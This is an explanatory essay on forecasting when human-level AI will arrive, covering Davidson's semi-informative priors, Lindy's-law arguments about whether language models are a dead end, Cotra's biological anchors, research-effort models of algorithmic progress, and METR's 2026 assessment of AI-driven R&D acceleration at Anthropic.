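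Over the same years, AI systems became far more capable, and spending grew much faster than Davidson's lower assumption. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, an amount Davidson's cautious scenario did not reach until 2036. The computation version can take account of such spending, because more spending means more trials. The calendar-year version counts only years, so its chance for a single year has barely moved, from 1 in 364 for 2021 to 1 in 370 for 2027.

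Davidson deliberately left out evidence about capabilities. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet reached human level. He presented the answer as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and warned that his forecasts for the next few years were too high because the AI of 2021 was clearly far from human level. The same limitation now makes the forecasts too low, because a rule that records only success or failure treats a year of rapid progress like a year with none.

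### Are the trials alike?

Davidson's method assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. But researchers could not have built human-level AI in 1957, because too many necessary steps were missing. Davidson tested how much this matters by dividing the goal into independent parts that all have to succeed, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because more of the same total chance fell in later decades.

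But this version assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are finished. If three independent parts are known to be unfinished after 64 years of work, and Laplace's rule applies to each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 20% if one part were left. Knowing how much work remains can therefore matter more than the record of failure. Davidson considers independent parts unrealistic, because someone who has found several parts easy should expect the others to be easier too.

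The years may also differ because advances come in bursts, which makes a year soon after a breakthrough more promising than an average one. The formula can't represent this, because its chance of success per trial can only fall.

Another weakness is that the method counts a failure on one route against every other route. Wu's model gives some support for counting failures this way, because its approaches share an unknown difficulty, but the effect was small in the example with easy and hard problems. The failures of small neural networks in the 1960s also turned out to be poor evidence about large ones.

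A forecaster who thinks old failures are irrelevant can start the count when the current route began. For deep learning, a natural starting date is 2012, when Krizhevsky's network won the ImageNet contest. The table shows the resulting forecasts for 2021 to 2036.

| Rule | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law | 20% | 67% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% |
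| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.0% |

Under Lindy's law, the forecast depends almost entirely on which failures the forecaster counts. Davidson's method has an advantage over the simpler rules because this choice hardly matters when the first-trial probability, *f*, is low. The drawback is that the forecast then depends almost entirely on *f*.

### Does a first trial exist?

The research institute Epoch AI published a sympathetic explanation of the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). It concluded that human-level AI this century is at least plausible and that the failure to build it so far is not strong evidence against it arriving soon. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay called the method "useless", arguing that AI research never had a clear-cut first trial, so the probability of success on that trial is meaningless and can't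 be used to estimate the chances of later ones.

The objection is right that no single year or project was the first attempt at human-level AI, but *f* need not refer to a real event. A forecaster can derive it from a judgment about a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. With one virtual success, this makes *f* equal to 1/301 for yearly trials and 1/3601 for monthly trials. Both give a 4.2% chance for 2021 to 2036, so the length of the trial doesn't affect the answer, unlike with Laplace's rule. The term "first-trial probability" can still mislead even a careful reader. Epoch AI's essay gives Davidson's as 4%, which is roughly his calendar-year forecast for 2036. With yearly trials, a first-trial probability of 4% would have meant a median wait of 24 years from 1956.

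The harder part of the objection is that no one wrote down a number like the 25% in 1956. Davidson chose it in 2021, when he already knew that the first 64 years of attempts had failed. A forecaster who lets that knowledge influence *f* and then applies the formula counts the same failures twice.

A record of good forecasts would help answer this doubt. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but he did not do so. The test would have to include technologies that never arrived, because leaving them out would make a high first-trial probability look better than it is.

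## If today's approach to AI is a dead end, how much later would human-level AI come?

Davidson's method counts every route to human-level AI together, but most of the money now goes into one of them, the large language model. These models learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and their developers then train them further, for example by rewarding correct answers. Several prominent researchers think this route cannot lead to human-level AI. If they are right, forecasts that extrapolate from recent models are too early, by an amount that depends on how long it takes to find a better approach.

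### What critics mean by a dead end

Some critics claim that language models can't become human-level AI, so a different approach will have to replace them. Others think the models need an extra ingredient, which would probably cause a shorter delay than a replacement because the chips, the data and most of the methods would carry over. Some also complain that language models draw money and people away from better routes. If so, human-level AI will come later than it could have, even if language models eventually reach it.

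Yann LeCun, the pioneer of convolutional networks, is the best-known advocate of replacing today's approach to AI. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). He has since left to start a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion from investors. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), AMI is building "world models", which are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

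LeCun repeated his view in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

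LeCun also argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI because text contains too little data, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text about a word long. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes by sight.

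The calculation shows that a small child takes in about as much raw data as a large model and that the supply of text is limited, but not that the child needs all that data. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and people who are born blind grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because companies already train their leading models on images as well as text.

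The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind are among those who want to add something to today's approach. Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Zahavy argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI should be able to run simulations in virtual environments before it derives formulas or writes code.

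François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, has said that OpenAI set back progress towards human-level AI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can check that figure, because we can't observe what would have happened had OpenAI acted differently. But the imbalance in spending is easy to see. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, complains that the companies all used similar techniques and data, and cites a report that one family of models, Claude 5.5, cost $10 billion to develop. That is ten times what LeCun raised for his company. However, some of the money spent on today's approach went into data centres that a better method could also use.

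### A survey of AI researchers

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. TechSpot presented this as the view of 76% of 475 researchers.

The 475 respondents to AAAI (2025) chose which themes to answer questions about, so probably far fewer than 475 gave that answer. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the question about human-level AI, between about 110 and 200 people gave the sceptical answer. Taking part in the survey was also voluntary. Among all respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Researchers at the companies that build the largest models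 may have known more about what was coming, though they also had more reason to be optimistic.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models, but asked only about scaling them up. Someone who expected language models to succeed after one modest improvement could still have answered "very unlikely". In the survey's section on reasoning, about 62% of those who answered thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which suggests many had in mind adding symbolic techniques to current approaches. The answers don't show how long respondents thought that would take. They also date from March 2025 or earlier, before most of the progress described below.

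### How the named limits have fared

According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel's report found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked a human-like memory for events and a deep understanding of physical reality. Specific limits like these are more useful to a forecaster than the label "dead end", because later systems can overcome them.

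ARC-AGI-3 tests several such abilities by putting an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaving it to work out how they behave. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported in March 2026 that humans could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | Not reported |
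| September | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 99% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the ARC Prize announcement that contains the September scores. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ARC Prize results for November. Anyone who took the March scores as proof of a permanent limit would have been wrong within six months.

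In the September result, ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic model of each environment, recording the state of the game and what each control did. Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was using the kind of method he had long recommended. If he is right, a company working on the existing approach added what was missing, and work on that approach did not have to stop while somebody looked for a replacement. Language models could therefore lack something essential without causing a long delay.

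Marcus also questioned how robust the ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and don't call the present route a dead end. They argue that when AI's effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve.

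ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this disagreement because its environments are verifiable, meaning that a system either completes a level or fails. The gap between the two setups is another reason for caution, since part of the perfect score depended on software adapted to OpenAI's models.

Some people who expect very fast progress also think that real limits remain. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, finds two plausible. One is the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so it can take notes but its weights don't change with experience. The other is poor data efficiency, meaning that today's models need far more data to learn a skill than LeCun's teenage driver does. Either limit could delay human-level AI, or companies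 could overcome it as quickly as they overcame ARC-AGI-3.

### Alexander's paradigm argument

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that human-level AI may not be far off even if it needs a new paradigm, as critics claim. He asks how different that paradigm would have to be. He thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He says LeCun would keep deep learning but not language models, while Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else.

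Alexander then applies Lindy's law, under which a wait that has lasted *t* years has a chance *s*/(*t* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Nine years have passed since then, so the law gives an even chance of an equally important advance within the next nine years and a 25% chance within the next three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago, which gives an even chance of another advance on that scale within the next sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

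People who expect language models to succeed often forecast human-level AI within three to five years. Alexander argues that someone who rejects language models should still see a substantial chance of a replacement by then. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that needing a new paradigm puts human-level AI decades away, though the numbers are less certain.

### Which event starts the clock?

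Alexander lists other landmarks, and the forecast depends heavily on which one a forecaster picks. The last row of the table, which is not from his list, applies to a method that people have sought since the field began.

| Last comparable event | Years since | Time until a 25% chance | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, models that reason step by step | 2 | 8 months | 71% |
| 2022, chatbots trained with human feedback | 4 | 16 months | 56% |
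| 2017, transformer | 9 | 3 years | 36% |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 24% |
| 1967, networks with several layers | 59 | 20 years | 8% |
| 1956, start of AI as a field | 70 | 23 years | 7% |

Picking the transformer makes sense if the missing advance is about as hard to find as the transformer was. But the critics usually want something more specific, a system that learns continually or understands the physical world, and a breakthrough as important as the transformer might provide neither ability. If people have sought the missing method for decades, all of that time counts as failed search, even though other great advances came in the meantime.

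The law also tends to be too optimistic soon after a breakthrough. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an 83% chance of an equally important advance by 2023. Alexander assumes in his own argument that none has come even by 2026, and the law would have given that only a one in nine chance. One case can't refute the law, but it does suggest that the law is less reliable soon after a breakthrough than long after one.

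A forecaster could estimate the rate from Alexander's whole list instead of the latest gap. After the first neural networks of the late 1950s, the list has three large steps, in 1967, 2010 and 2017. That is about one every 23 years, which at a constant rate gives about a 20% chance of another within five years. This rate is probably too low for the present, because far fewer people worked on AI for most of those decades.

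### More researchers, and what they work on

Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries may be gone. He answers that fields gain researchers as they age, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast. He therefore treats the wait predicted by Lindy's law as an upper bound.

We can estimate how much growth in research matters by measuring the wait for a breakthrough in effort instead of years. Suppose work on new paradigms grows by 11% a year, as the number of AI papers had in Davidson's data. Lindy's law then gives an even chance that the next breakthrough needs no more effort than people have spent since 2017. Researchers would match that effort in 4.6 years instead of nine, and the chance of a breakthrough within five years would rise from 36% to 53%.

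But this calculation assumes that the search for new paradigms is growing, and most new AI researchers may be improving language models instead. If work on alternatives has been shrinking by 5% a year and continues to, the five-year chance is 28%. If Chollet is right about diverted effort, human-level AI could come later than Alexander's upper bound.

Alexander expects little exploration for now. He writes that the leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms as long as language models keep improving with more computing power. If that improvement stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try existing proposals, after which progress will continue from where it left off.

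A delay of a few months seems short. Suppose there are twenty serious proposals, five companies each test one at a time without repeating another's work, and each test takes half a year. If exactly one proposal is sound, the companies will need 15 months on average to find it and could need two years. They would take longer if they kept failures secret and so repeated each other's failed tests. The right proposal may also not be on the list, or may need changes before it works, as early neural networks did.

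### From an idea to a large system

A new paradigm would take time to produce human-level AI after its invention. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time scaling up, and that the data centres now exist. A company willing to bet on a paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

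His reply is convincing if the new method runs well on existing chips and learns from existing data. LeCun's world models might do both, since there is plenty of video to learn from. A method that has to learn by acting in the physical world would need robots or very good simulators, because data centres alone can't supply that experience. Hardware could also hold a new method back, as it once held back neural networks, because the enormous stock of machines companies have built for one kind of network may not suit another.

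It also takes time to recognise a good idea. A new method will probably do worse at first than language models, which thousands of people have spent years improving. Its inventors will have to persuade a company to pay for a large test before the results look impressive. Three years from invention to human-level AI is therefore a reasonable guess, though it could take much less time if AI systems do most of the engineering.

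### One new paradigm or two

The calculation so far assumes that a single new paradigm is enough. Critics often name several missing abilities, and one discovery may not supply them all.

Suppose human-level AI needs two discoveries, and the wait for each follows the distribution that Lindy's law gives nine years after the transformer. If researchers can begin looking for one only after finding the other, the chance of finding both within five years is 8%, compared with 36% for a single discovery, and the median wait is 28 years instead of 9. If they can look for both from the start, the five-year chance is 13% and the median wait is about 22 years. The median more than doubles in both cases because each wait has a heavy tail, so needing a second discovery greatly increases the risk of a long delay.

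### Combining the two possibilities

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether language models are a dead end. It is enough to give each possibility a probability and combine the forecasts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's route fails. If it doesn't fail, there is a 60% chance of human-level AI within five years. If it does, the arrival of a replacement follows Lindy's law with a nine-year clock, which gives 5/14, or about 36%, in five years. The total is

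0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 36% ≈ 48%.

If a replacement also needs three years of scaling up, somebody has to invent it within the next two years. The chance of that is 2/11, or 18%, and the total falls to about 39%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance within five years, no scale-up lag | With a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 39% |
| Today's route is certain to fail | 36% | 18% |
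| 80% chance that today's route fails | 41% | 27% |
| If today's route works, 80% chance within five years | 58% | 49% |
| Work on new paradigms grows by 11% a year | 56% | 44% |
| Sixteen-year clock for the replacement | 42% | 36% |
| Seventy-year clock for the replacement | 33% | 31% |
| Two new paradigms, one after the other | 34% | 31% |

Unless today's approach is very likely to fail, most of the chance of human-level AI within five years comes from the possibility that it works. Someone who wants to improve this forecast would therefore do better to study how fast language models are improving before estimating exactly how long a replacement would take. The 60% may be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.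 His milestone is narrower than human-level AI, but he expects it to lead quickly to human-level AI.

Under the same assumptions, if today's route works and has a constant hazard rate, a 60% chance of reaching human-level AI within five years implies a median wait of 3.8 years. If the route fails, the median wait is 9 years, or 12 with the scale-up lag. A dead end would therefore add about five to eight years to the median wait. The difference is much larger in the tail, where the chance of waiting more than twenty years is under 3% if the route works but 31% if it fails, even with no lag.

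For a forecaster who starts from even odds, five more years without human-level AI should raise the probability that today's approach is a dead end to only 62%, ignoring the lag. The increase is small because a replacement would probably have failed to arrive as well. Evidence about whether the models are still improving would be more informative than the fact that they had not yet succeeded.

This mixture treats the two routes' waiting times as unrelated, so it may understate the delay. As in Wu's model, a failure of language models could mean that the whole problem is hard, in which case a replacement would probably take longer too. Some outcomes also fit neither category. If a language model with a new kind of memory reaches human level, critics and developers could disagree about whether the old route failed. A forecaster should count that outcome as a success with a short delay.

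### A paradigm based on the brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, also expects language models to fail, but his forecast of what happens next differs greatly from Alexander's. He doubts that any language model will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Humans can do such things with a brain whose design fits into a fairly small genome. Byrnes thinks this ability comes mostly from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to use roughly one learning method throughout. Humans used that method to invent farming and rockets, although evolution shaped it for neither. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method, not yet discovered, that can reach human level and go beyond it.

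He thinks language models get nearly all their power by imitating human text, so existing human knowledge limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, so it would look useless for a long time. But a system able to reach human understanding could probably surpass it with little further work.

His estimates are extreme. He expects that a single gaming graphics chip could be enough to train and run human-level AI. Once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks superintelligence could be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and at most about two calendar years. If he is right, a dead end would lead to a long wait with few signs of progress, and then human-level AI would arrive very suddenly.

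Other researchers replied that a weaker version of such a method would come first. It would probably waste computing power, so companies would run it in large data centres long before anyone could run it on one chip, and they might combine it with language models. More than a year before a superintelligence fits on a gaming chip, somebody should be able to build a larger system that does much of AI research. The critics also pointed out that a simple idea can take years to make useful. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but companies needed many years to turn that idea into today's systems.

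Another reply was that evolution improves things in small steps, so if the brain's method grew out of many changes that each helped, people who copy it should see gradual progress too. Byrnes's defenders answered that engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder machines, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might find that nothing worked until the last piece was in place.

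The two sides also interpret the history of game-playing AI differently. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without imitating human games. He argues that it took a lot of work to match a skilled human and then very little to go far beyond one. One critic estimated that going far beyond a skilled human would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power as matching one. AI as a whole also took years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go. That record supports the critics' view that progress would be slower, though board games are a weak guide to a system that has to learn about the whole world.

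Byrnes argues that good ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can go undiscovered for a long time. He is answering people who also object that, given the money available, someone would already have found a method this powerful. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, which counts partly against him because he had expected language models to remain research tools in the same category as a search engine. AI systems of the present kind might therefore help researchers find the approach that replaces them.

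Byrnes's theory shortens the scale-up lag but probably lengthens the clock. With a lag of at most two years, the mixture with a nine-year clock gives a 42% to 48% chance of human-level AI within five years. But Byrnes himself says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns, without success. A seventy-year clock seems fairer for such a search. It lowers the five-year chance to about 33%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that he is wrong about language models.

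## How do forecasts of human-level AI represent the search for better methods?

The calculations about a new paradigm modeled the timing of the search separately. Most quantitative forecasts of human-level AI instead represent the search as an amount of computation or research effort, and predict when developers will have supplied enough of it.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and when a developer could afford that much. She based the amount on a weighted average of several estimates from biology, which she called anchors.

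The anchors differ greatly in how much searching they assume. The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons first appeared. Evolution is a blind search, and this total includes its dead ends. Cotra put it at about 10⁴¹ operations, from 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution at 10²⁵ operations a second. That estimate includes only nematode worms because they are so numerous. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, gives 10⁴⁵.

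The lifetime anchor, at the other extreme, is the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it performs 10²⁴, only about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. Under this anchor, researchers already have a learning method as good as the one evolution produced, so they have no searching left to do. Under most of the anchors in between, developers use known methods to train a network about as powerful as a brain. The computation needed then depends on whether the system has to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

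Cotra compared these amounts with the growth of "effective" computation, which is the computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The table shows how long effective computation would take to reach each amount if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 10²³ operations. Cotra and her successors expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. According to data from Epoch AI, it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

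| Amount of computation | Operations | Wait at 3.6 times a year | Wait at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 1 year |
| Middle of the range | 10³⁵ | 22 years | 12 years |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 32 years | 17 years |

Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, later than the middle row implies, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

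Cotra's anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, but the choice among them hardly affected her median because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, where she expected better algorithms to cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.3 a year and the real factor was about 3. Her main source, the image recognition test that Davidson also used, implied about 1.7. She then lowered the figure, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this test.

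Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research, and the median forecast moved to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the median moved to 2030. Cotra had considered in detail how much blind searching evolution needed, but her forecast failed because she underestimated how fast human researchers were finding better algorithms.

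### An equation for ideas

Later forecasters calculate algorithmic progress from the effort that goes into research, usually with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × research effort.

Here *S* is software efficiency. If *S* is 3, developers need a third of the computation they needed at the start to reach the same performance. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate of *S*, which is research effort divided by *S*^β. So β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

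Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| β | Second doubling, with constant effort | Fifth doubling, with constant effort | Yearly growth in effort needed for a doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 41% |
| 1 | 2 years | 16 years | 100% |
| 2 | 4 years | 256 years | 300% |

If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at that rate divided by β. Some versions also raise effort to a power, λ, which can allow for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, perhaps because rival teams repeat each other's dead ends.

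The equation has no separate term for failure. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a year, and each has a 5% chance of raising efficiency by 2%. About 50 will succeed, and efficiency will rise by a factor of about 2.7. In about two years out of three, the factor will be between 2.3 and 3.1, so chance makes little difference. The other 950 or so experiments lower the average progress per experiment, so a forecaster doesn't need to model them separately.

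Now suppose that only one experiment in 1,000 succeeds, but that each success multiplies efficiency by 2.7. The long-run growth rate is the same, but the company makes no progress in 37% of years, and in 26% it has at least two successes, which raise efficiency at least sevenfold. The equation is the same for both companies, and although it describes the first well, it gives only an average over many years for the second.

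### Research taste and experiment throughput

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calculates research effort by multiplying two factors. The first is experiment throughput, the number of experiments a project can run in a given time. The second is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, measured by progress per experiment. The model therefore allows for both views of invention, since a company can make more attempts, or choose better ones and waste fewer on dead ends.

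The forecast has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The forecasters estimate when this will happen by extrapolating the "time horizon", a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher, and the AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher". In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself.

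Automated coding raises throughput only up to a point, because every experiment also needs computing power. Even when programs take almost no time to write, experiments still have to wait for chips, so further progress with the same chips must come mainly from better taste in choosing experiments.

Better research taste can make progress accelerate on its own only if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of making software more efficient. In a simplified model, each doubling of software efficiency makes AI's research taste 2^*m* times better, but the next doubling needs 2^β times as much effort, so it takes 2^(β−*m*) times as long. Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the one before if *m* is greater than β, while a smaller *m* means progress slows down unless the company adds computing power.

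The forecasters estimated *m* partly from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability at other skills. With their median values, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The doublings became faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% each took at most 70% as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 26 years in the median case, but only 3.2 years if each took 70% as long as the one before. Whether the process is slow or explosive therefore depends on small differences in two numbers that nobody can measure well.

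The forecasters' previous model, built for *AI 2027*, gave a median date of January 2027 for a "superhuman coder". Their December 2025 model gave December 2031. Most of the five-year difference came from changes in how the forecasters represented research.

| Change from the earlier model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power, not only labour | 1 year |
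| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New estimates of other quantities, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting a mistake in the earlier model, which had implicitly set β to zero, meaning that ideas do not get harder to find.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added another way to forecast when coding will be automated (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They estimate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a constant pace. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed for full automation at 20 times. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. After the three weighed other evidence, their median forecasts for automated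 coding were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

### What AI companies spend on experiments

Companies' accounts give some idea of how much they search for better methods. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computation for research and development with the cost of training the models they released.

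| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D computation | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The 90% in the table paid for small trial runs that prepared for a successful large one, synthetic training data, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and machines that stood idle between experiments. It is therefore not the share of OpenAI's attempts that were dead ends. Many of the trial runs succeeded, since their purpose was to check that a method still worked at a larger scale. Most of this work probably also refined existing methods, which March would call exploitation. The exploration rate is unknown because the accounts do not show how much OpenAI spent on new approaches.

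These figures suggest that a rival with OpenAI's recipes and data could in principle have skipped up to nine-tenths of the spending. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final training. Of MiniMax and Z.ai, only MiniMax fits this pattern, and its share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. The share falls to about 12% if that model's training is excluded.

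OpenAI's figure is an estimate. According to Epoch AI, press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion for research. The reports were based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

### If computing power grows more slowly

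If most research computation is used for experiments, a shortage of chips would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of large models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the ideas equation to estimate the delay. They assumed that only computing power for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is λ/β times that of experimental computing power.

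Computing power contributes to AI progress through both training and research. Time horizons and computing power had both grown at steady rates since 2019, and Whitfill and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional. If computing power grew half as fast, time horizons would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half of the time by 2029 on the old trend, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. For AI that completes such tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

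Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family used the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. Time horizons rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, as the theory requires, though the rise levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts of computation. The researchers did not regard this as decisive.

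The strongest assumption is that research labour does not limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed it by adding human staff to their model, and found that halving the growth of computing power would still slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But they assumed that human staff would follow its past trend. If AI systems multiply the amount of research labour, algorithms could improve faster even while computing power grows more slowly, and the delays could be much shorter.

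### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides the most direct evidence so far on whether this is happening. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

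According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

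When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

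Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

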